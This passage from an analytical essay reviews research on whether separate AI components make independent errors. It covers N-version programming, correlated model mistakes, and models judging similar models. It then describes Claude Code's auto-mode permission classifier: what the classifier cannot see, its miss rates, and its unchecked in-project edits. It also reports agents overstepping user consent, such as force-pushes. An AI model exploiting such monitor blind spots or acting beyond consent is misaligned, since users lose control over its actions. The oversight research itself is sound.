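Almost all the coincidences came from two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. The Rust programs made mistakes only in conditions 9 and 14,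 and at least two of them failed together on 419 inputs, so those two conditions account for at least 419 of the 429 coincidences.

Conditions 3 and 10 are ambiguous about how to measure the angle at a corner. A programmer can measure the angle inside the corner and compare it with π − ε, or measure the angle outside and compare it with π + ε. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not under the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires. The reference program measures the inside angle, so programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro that measured the outside angle counted as wrong when the methods disagreed. The cosine fault of 1986 was very similar, but Knight and Leveson blamed it on the programmers' weak grasp of numerical analysis, whereas Ron and colleagues blame the specification.

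Ron and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in the specification explain most of the errors. That explanation fits the angle errors better than the circle errors, where the specification is clear and the programs compute the wrong result. Hard passages and ambiguous ones need different remedies. A more capable reader can get a hard passage right, and none of the accepted programs from OpenAI Codex failed on any input. An ambiguous passage lacks information that even the best reader needs. Faults outside the circle conditions can explain at most ten of the coincidences, so the experiment gives good evidence about hard passages and very little about ambiguous ones.

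The circle fault also limited how much voting helped. When Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, mean failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. 68 per cent of groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the mean for single programs would have been about 173.

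If 18 of the 48 programs share the circle fault, 5,406 of the groups of three contain at least two of them and fail on the same 419 inputs. The mean number of failures per group would then be 130.96, almost exactly the observed figure. On those inputs, a program picked at random would have a 37.5 per cent chance of failing and a group of three a 31 per cent chance, so voting hardly helps. A pair that fails only when both programs fail would have a 13.6 per cent chance.

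### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of tasks. The researchers gave twelve language models 224 problems from programming contests, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared failures on the remaining tests. On average, 65.9 per cent of the pairs of programs for a problem failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 71.8 per cent.

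To measure the practical effect, they simulated majority votes and divided the gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have produced. This ratio was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. The chance of passing every test for a problem rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the ratio fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five.

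Mixing prompt styles made little difference. Groups of three realised 0.41 of the possible gain with a single style and 0.44 with mixed styles, even though one style explicitly asked for unconventional solutions. This is discouraging for designs where one model writes the goal and the constraints in separate calls, but no prompt in these experiments asked for prohibitions.

Accuracy also mattered more than diversity at the highest levels of reliability. The best two-model combination reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two models, reached 0.98 alone.

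Nogueira and colleagues then inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, about whether equal values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same underlying error of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Two translators could similarly fail on different requests in a small test and still share a misconception that would make them fail together on others.

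### Pairs that fail only when both members fail

Voting needs at least three versions, but Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs of programs and counted a pair as failing on an input only if both programs failed on it. For three contest problems, they compared programs from 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to an online judge before language models were in common use.

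Their measure is the mean failure probability of single programs divided by that of pairs. If single programs fail on one input in 10,000 and failures are independent, a pair fails on one in 100 million, so the ratio is 10,000. The table gives their results for two of the problems. The 3n+1 problem concerns the sequences that an arithmetic rule produces from the numbers in a given range. In Factovisors, the program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another.

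| | 3n+1 | Factovisors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability of one program | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ratio if failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model-written programs | 3,344 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |

Pairs of one human-written and one model-written program did best on both problems. Neither all-human nor all-model pairs were consistently better than the other. On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, human pairs reached a ratio of 2,093 and model pairs 1,206, at a failure probability of one in 100,000.

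These ratios are large partly because most programs in the filtered pools passed every test, and a pair that includes such a program never fails. If only one program in a hundred has any fault, the ratio is at least 100 even when all the faulty programs fail on identical inputs. Every translator of open-ended requests sometimes fails, so the ranking of the pairs is more likely to apply to translators than the ratios are. Almeida and colleagues also warn that at very low failure rates a single remaining type of fault can inflate the result.

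The data for 3n+1 may explain why the mixed pairs did so well. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, human programs failed about 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 2.5 per cent for programs from commercial models. Each input is a number from 1 to 100 followed by a number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 combinations. The common human fault was therefore presumably to assume that the smaller number always comes first, which is a misreading of the problem rather than an arithmetic error. The commercial models may have avoided it because their training data included discussions of the problem, which Almeida and colleagues acknowledge have long been online. The smaller open models also did poorly on these inputs.

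The mixed pair benefited because one member apparently incorporated knowledge that the other lacked. In some pools, the mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

The studies disagree about whether writing versions in different programming languages makes their failures more independent. On 3n+1, pairing a model-written C++ program with a model-written Java program gave a ratio of 44,378, more than twice what independence would give at that failure rate. But Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit across 224 problems, with 0.44 of the possible gain for mixed languages and 0.37 for a single one, and most of the cross-language pairs that Ron and colleagues compared failed identically. The broader evidence deserves more weight. Writing an agent's goal in PDDL and its constraints in temporal logic would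 be a similar measure, and these results give little reason to expect much independence from the difference in language alone.

### From programs to goals and constraints

Voting does not work for an agent with a goal translator and a constraint translator. A voting routine compares outputs that should be identical, but these translators produce different kinds of output, such as "delete every old branch" and "never change the server". Adding a third translator would allow a vote on the goal or on the constraints, but not between them.

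The results for pairs of programs are closer to the agent's case, because a misread goal does harm only if the constraints also fail. They still overstate the benefit of separate components, because Almeida and colleagues count a pair as successful whenever either program is right, which ignores false blocks and undone tasks. On the Gothenburg railway, a fault in either program can similarly stop the trains.

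A deeper difference is that all these experimenters fixed the correct meaning in advance. Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, compared every program with a reference program, and the other two groups used test suites with known answers. Nogueira and colleagues removed six problems for allowing more than one valid output. A program counted as correct if it matched the reference, even if the specification's writer would not have wanted that result. So none of the experiments tested whether a reader had understood what the writer wanted, which is the main difficulty with "clean up old branches".

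Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence because the problems are self-contained and unambiguous, and they expect no more independence in ordinary software. Ambiguity in requests to an agent could increase or reduce independence. Two translators will often disagree when readers divide evenly between two meanings of a phrase, so the veto will catch many misreadings, but it will catch few if nearly all readers prefer the same wrong meaning.

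An experiment could settle this by varying the specification while keeping the author's intention fixed, but The Shape of Code reports that its author knows of no published study of whether a shared specification causes common mistakes. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three notations for one experiment, but the same person wrote all three. Knight and Leveson also describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that is closer to using two translators. Its engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked them mathematically for consistency before programming began, which exposed faults in the specifications early enough to repair them. A developer could check a goal against its constraints in the same way before the agent acts. But the check would find no conflict if both translators had taken "branches" to include the ones on the server.

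## Do different language models make different mistakes?

A developer can have one company's model write the goal and another company's model write the constraints. This protects the user only if the two models tend to misread different requests. Researchers have measured how much models' mistakes overlap, but mostly on exam questions and true-or-false claims, which have known answers. There is much less evidence on ambiguous requests.

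### Three measures of shared error

Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 of the questions, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong option.

The simplest measure is how often the models agree when both are wrong, which here is 60 per cent. Models that picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. This measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

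The error correlation r adjusts for the overlap expected by chance. If the errors were independent, the models would both be wrong on about 4 questions. They are both wrong on 10, so r = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. However, two different wrong answers to the same question count as a shared error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that separates different wrong answers. It also allows for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right:

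CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two models in the example give the same answer on 76 questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 65.3 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so CAPA is about 0.31. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. Where the data include each model's probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities instead of the chosen answers.

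For a veto, r can therefore overstate the risk, since constraints based on a different misreading may still block the harmful action.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers on two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 per cent on Helm. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 per cent of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

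Random choice is a weak baseline, because exam writers pick wrong options that will tempt people. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures, because two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing an error. Comparisons between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the averages.

Kim and colleagues made such comparisons with a regression. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. The link with accuracy also appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, with human ratings as the standard.

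Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Two accurate models may fail together less often than two weak ones, because each fails less often. But a developer who picks the best model from each of two companies should expect the models' errors to overlap more than those of two average models.

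### Judges prefer models similar to themselves

In some designs, a second model reviews the first model's work instead of writing its own constraints. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

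Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent.

Shared errors can produce this pattern without favouritism, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. A model reviewing an agent's goal would likewise tend to approve the misreadings it shares.

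### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, judge whether claims from five datasets were true. The models came from five families, and the study compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families.

In the main comparison, the researchers read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. A logistic probe uses logistic regression to fit a boundary between the two groups.

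| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors on both kinds of probe, but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. In the joint-miss formula, the correlation term accounted for only about half of these shared errors, so the fall in correlation reduced their rate by about one percentage point.

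The comparison is also biased against mixed pairs. Two families contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the logistic figures were 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair, and the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8 and 8.9 per cent. Among models of similar size, mixed pairs showed no reliable advantage on either measure, although that comparison had little data.

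Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 per cent. A developer would therefore learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models. Accuracy also made more difference than family. Replacing the models' own yes-or-no answers with mass-mean probes reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent, although the errors were just as correlated.

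All these pairs contain two different models. Many developers would otherwise call one model twice, and compared with that, using a second model seems to help more. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from the best model in a pool with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers and 0.42 between different models. Suppose two translators each err on 20 per cent of requests, roughly the rate for those six models. The joint-miss formula then implies that a second call to the same model would catch 16 per cent of the first call's errors, while a call to a different model would catch 46 per cent.

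Chen measured a smaller benefit from combining answers. Groups of three different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best model. A veto can gain more because it needs only one of the two translators to be right, but it also causes false blocks.

### A check that needs no answer key

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that works without them. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models both accept the pair, they share an error.

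Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check detects those shared errors. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Those answers are consistent, so without an answer key we can't tell them from correct ones. The check therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors but no useful maximum.

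Depending on the dataset, the check detected 71 to 98 per cent of the shared errors in the models' yes-or-no answers. But the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces contradictions. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30 to 78 per cent. For probes, the range was 5 to 77 per cent. A model trained to answer consistently rarely contradicts itself, so its errors are the hardest to detect this way.

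The probes' confidence can help identify some of the false claims that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims accepted by both probes according to how close either probe was to rejecting them. Of the most doubtful tenth, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent overall.

A developer could adapt the check by asking a constraint translator, in separate calls, whether the programmer would allow deletions on the server and whether the programmer would object to them. If it answers yes to both, the answers contradict each other. But a translator that wrongly takes "branches" to include the ones on the server would answer yes and then no. Those answers are consistent, so the check would miss the mistake.

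### Larger panels

If one extra model catches too few errors, a developer might add several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges with an average error correlation r, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

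k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With a correlation (r) of 0.391 between judges, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes and two judges are worth 1.44. Adding more judges cannot raise the total above about 2.6 votes. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those 319.

Using models from different companies again did little to prevent shared mistakes. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

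Kohli attributes only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to shared difficulty, which he measures by how much people disagreed about an item. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of shared failures, because an item that people find easy may still be hard for most language models.

Panels of open-ended translators may do worse than multiple-choice tests suggest. Chen measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question, since no vote can then produce the right answer. All 67 models in one pool failed on 17 of 330 open-ended maths problems (5.2 per cent). On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model failed on the same 10. In a large pool, at least one model will usually guess the right option, but a translator has no options to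 guess from.

Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. With only two translators, r and their two error rates determine exactly how often both fail.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Shared errors only partly explain why the vote did worse, because the panel also included models with accuracy below 60 per cent that could outvote better ones.

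At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but all 15 were right on only 31 per cent. A panel in which any member can veto would act only on unanimous answers, so it would have stopped on about two thirds of the questions, even though the first figure might seem to favour it.

### Ambiguous requests

Of these tests, Kohli's is the most like reading a request, because people often disagree about its sentences, but it still counts the majority's reading as correct. No study seems to directly measure how often two models misread the same ambiguous request. The closest evidence is about requests for database queries.

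*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, on requests with two reasonable readings. For example, "the average rental price per day" for a group of films can mean the average of each film's daily price, or the average price divided by the average rental period. All four models computed the first, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the second.

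In 61 of their tests, one of the two readings followed a convention of existing benchmarks, such as returning a single row when several tie for first place. When a model's main answer matched either reading, it matched the conventional one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

A shared preference this strong would produce correlated errors even if nothing else linked the models. Suppose users mean each reading half the time, and two models each independently choose the conventional reading with probability q. Each model then errs on half the requests, and the correlation between their errors is (2q − 1)², which is 0.27 when q is 76 per cent and 0.67 when q is 91 per cent. When the user means the less conventional reading, both models miss it in 58 to 83 per cent of cases.

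Xu and colleagues don't report how strongly the models' errors are correlated, but this can be roughly estimated from their results on the BIRD benchmark. They confirmed that 79 of its questions had a second valid reading besides the one in the answer key. Four models gave 316 answers to these questions, and 99 of the answers followed the second reading. If the models had chosen it independently at that average rate, we would expect all four to choose it on fewer than one of the 79 questions, but they did so on 17. For example, when asked "Who is the tallest superhero?", all four models returned the two heroes who tie, while the key lists only one. If any two of these models had served as goal translator and constraint translator, both would have missed the key's meaning on all 17 questions.

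The models' shared choice on BIRD's questions about ties and counting was usually the opposite of the benchmark convention they had followed in the other tests. So a developer can't assume that models always share the same default, or correct for it with a fixed rule.

Calling one model repeatedly is also a poor way to find out that a request is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that on 50 to 73 per cent of coding tasks with missing details, ten programs written by the same model all behaved identically.

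Two models can agree on an ambiguous question without sharing a mistake. *Not What You Meant* (2026) used logic problems whose answers can depend on which formal meaning of "not" is used. When the meaning wasn't specified, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers in every group of cases, while open models varied more. Where the possible meanings led to different answers, both models replied that the answer could not be determined. A constraint translator that replied that it could not determine what "clean up old branches" meant would protect the programmer.

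Models can also differ because they know different things. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that knows only one of the films can give only that film's answer. Larger models could reach more of the valid answers in the paper's tests, so these differences between leading models will probably shrink. Two translators with different information about the programmer's project could still differ in this way, even if both were the same model.

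## What the constraint translator is allowed to see

Shared information can lead even two different models to make the same mistake. In many agents, the constraint translator reads the goal translator's output as well as the request. Suppose a user who means only local branches asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the goal translator turns this into "delete branches with no commit in 90 days, here and on the server". The request didn't say whether to include the server. A constraint translator that reads this goal will probably repeat the mistake, writing rules for deleting server branches carefully, such as protecting the main branch, instead of a rule against deleting them at all.

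A sensible person who saw the goal would be swayed by it too. Suppose the constraint translator, using the request alone, assigns a 30 per cent probability to the programmer having meant the server as well. Given that the goal translator picks the right meaning nine times in ten, seeing a goal that includes the server should raise that probability to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 79 per cent. This is a good way to guess what the programmer meant, but it disables the check when the goal is wrong.

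The joint-miss rate shows the damage. Let c be the probability that the constraint translator simply adopts the goal translator's reading, and assume that its constraints are then adequate if and only if that reading is right. The rest of the time it reads the request independently and fails with probability p₂. Then

J = p₁ [c + (1 − c) p₂].

With p₁ at 10 per cent, p₂ at 20 per cent and c at one half, showing the constraint translator the goal raises joint misses from 2 to 6 per cent of requests. But the constraint translator's own error rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent, because most of the goals it copies are correct. A developer who tested the constraint translator alone would conclude that seeing the goal had improved it.

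### Wrong drafts pull later answers towards them

Language models are swayed by text in their context even when they have good reason not to be. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, each with an incorrect draft solution and an instruction to check the draft before solving the problem. On the maths problems, most of the open-weight models were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than they were without a draft. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 78 to 42 per cent. Solutions written with the draft in view were also more similar to it in structure than solutions written without it. Labelling the draft as incorrect did not restore the lost accuracy.

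The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On one set of 21 maths problems, GPT-5 fell from 91 to 85 per cent when given a wrong draft, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99 per cent. Today's leading models may be affected even less, at least on problems where they can check an answer. But a model has nothing to check its reading of "clean up old branches" against, because the wrong reading is as coherent as the right one.

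### Tests written after faulty code

Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected ones. Language models now often write both the code and the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code first affects the tests a model writes.

The researchers had five models write solutions to programming tasks from three benchmarks and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. Each model then wrote tests in one of two workflows. In the first, the conversation already contained the task description and the faulty program, as if the model had just written it. In the second, a fresh conversation contained only the description. A fault counted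 as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with about 25 per cent for tests written independently. The gap appeared for all five models and ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points. Supplying the code in a fresh prompt reduced detection by a similar amount. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, did not close the gap.

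The independent tests often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, but they detected it more often when they did. They were no more numerous and covered no more of the code. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference lies in the tests' expected results. A test written after the code may use an input on which the code fails, but record the wrong answer as the correct one.

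Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults. Some misses presumably come from the shared description and the models' shared tendencies, and others from tests that lacked the right input. Hiding the code therefore removes only one source of joint failure. On one benchmark, tests written from weakened descriptions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code. But the faulty programs were written from the full descriptions, so this does not show what happens when the code and the tests are both written from the same vague description.

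### Specifications written from a requirement and a wrong program

A formal specification is closer to a constraint than a test is, because it states a condition that every run of a program must satisfy. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models write formal specifications, giving them each written requirement together with a program that someone had submitted to a programming contest. The models were not told that 903 of the programs were wrong. A verifier then tried to prove that each program met its specification. If the program was wrong, a faithful specification should make that proof fail.

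| Result for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with valid syntax | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Faithful: matches the requirement and exposes the error | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Misled: follows the program's wrong behaviour, so the program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak: demands too little, so the program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Wrong: the program fails, but the specification doesn't match the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
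| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |

Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. All three wrote more misled specifications, which copied the program's error, than weak ones, which were too loose to catch it.

The misled group, at 3 to 5 per cent of the programs, understates how often the code misled the models. The verifier rarely proved anything about programs with loops, even correct ones, so a misled specification for such a program would usually fail for unrelated reasons. Among programs without loops, 22 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's valid specifications were misled, compared with 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 9 per cent for GPT-5.5. The "wrong" specifications also accepted at least 60 per cent of the incorrect answers that the researchers tried on them, so some of those specifications may have followed the code too. All these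 counts are approximate because the sorting was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgement.

For correct programs, the verifier could prove 18.5 per cent of the specifications that models wrote from the requirement and the code, but only 9.3 per cent of those they wrote from the requirement and the program's inputs and outputs, without seeing the code. A proof needs details that the requirement does not contain, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop.

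Wang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the model worked out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone before seeing the program. Across the three models, the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose only from 676 to 680. Letting the model revise its work with feedback from the verifier raised the total to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without. An independent first reading offers little protection if the model can rewrite it after seeing the other translator's work.

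A model can also notice an error and still write a specification that includes it. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, planted bugs in short C programs and asked the model DeepSeek-R1 for specifications without giving it a requirement. It noticed the bug in 110 of 150 attempts on programs with their original function names, but in every reasoning trace the researchers examined, it decided to specify the code as given. When they changed the prompt to ask for the intended behaviour, the specifications moved closer to it. So a constraint translator that sees the goal needs to be told that its job is to limit what the user would object to, not to describe what the goal requires.

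### How far the comparison with goals and constraints holds

An agent's goal and constraints are like code and its tests, because both parts of each pair are written from a single plain-language request. The code or goal determines what the machine does, and the tests or constraints determine whether the result is acceptable. A misreading of the request can still produce well-formed code or a well-formed goal, and tests or constraints based on the same misreading will not catch the error.

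But a wrong goal may distort constraints less than wrong code distorts tests, because a constraint only has to exclude harmful answers, while a test needs the exact right one. This may be particularly true if some of the constraints come from standing rules. Most of the faults in these experiments are also likely to be programming errors that a careful reader of the description could find, unlike the misread branch request.

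The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a mistaken test wastes some of a programmer's time before the code is in use, while a mistaken constraint stops an agent in the middle of a task. These experiments are good evidence that one output contaminates the other, but their percentages do not apply to agents.

### A checker that cannot read the agent's explanations

The branch request comes from the AI company Anthropic's log of incidents with its agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands, and users approved nearly all of them. In its auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions instead.

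Auto mode uses a classifier to judge each action just before it runs, rather than writing constraints in advance. The classifier uses a fixed set of rules and the user's messages. It still has to work out from those messages what the agent may do, so it does the constraint translator's job one action at a time. Reading files and editing files inside the project skip this check. For other actions, a fast stage that leans towards blocking either allows the action or flags it, and a slower stage reasons about flagged actions before deciding.

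Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. It does not see the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It also does not see the results of commands, which may include instructions planted in a web page or file. For the same reason, some designers keep untrusted content away from the models that write permission policies.

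Anthropic compared this choice of inputs with two others. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of its commands made the classifier worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic thinks this happened because the longer transcript was harder to read and the agent's framing influenced the decision. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest cases, since it had no request to misread. But it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it could not see that they had given permission.

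This is the most direct evidence on what a checker should see, but it is limited. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and it added explanations and command results at the same time, so either could have caused the harm.

### What auto mode catches and misses

In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for the full system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overstepping. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the cases of overstepping. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

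The fast stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, using the fast stage alone would stop about one extra dangerous action in every 10,000 actions and block about 810 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous action is nearly 800 times as bad as a false block. A false block does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, but a dangerous action is unlikely to be 800 times as bad for every kind of harm.

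In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes submitted for review) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The classifier never saw the agent's explanations, so they cannot have caused these mistakes. The agent and the classifier each read too much into the same words from the user.

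Anthropic's later *permission modes* documentation describes a stricter approach to consent. An approval must now name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push unless the user also names the branch. A prohibition such as "don't push" needs no such detail to take effect. Misread consent is therefore more likely to cause a false block than to cause a joint miss.

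A larger comparison followed in August 2026, when Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

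A second checker that approves almost everything adds little, even if its errors are nearly independent of the first's. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both missed 110, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The error correlation is only about 0.09, yet adding the human to auto mode would have reduced misses only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

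The study tested attention more than understanding, because the planted commands were obviously dangerous and did not come from a misread request. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects. In ordinary use, though, people reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, compared with 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests, so results from outside researchers deserve particular attention.

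### Outside tests on ambiguous requests

Those results are much worse, mainly because the researchers chose harder requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, in which the purpose was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70 per cent of those that went too far and blocked 32 per cent of the legitimate ones. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already listed ambiguous intent as one reason a risky action might get through.

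Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on three products. The permission checkers missed 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. The Codex checker had the most information, since it can read shortened command results and look things up itself. But each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the rates are not a fair ranking.

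The researchers then found out why the checkers did so badly. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files. No checker could have deduced such a rule, though a cautious one could have blocked the action for lack of clear permission. The researchers then had nine models judge the same actions with different inputs, to separate the effect of missing rules from that of missing facts.

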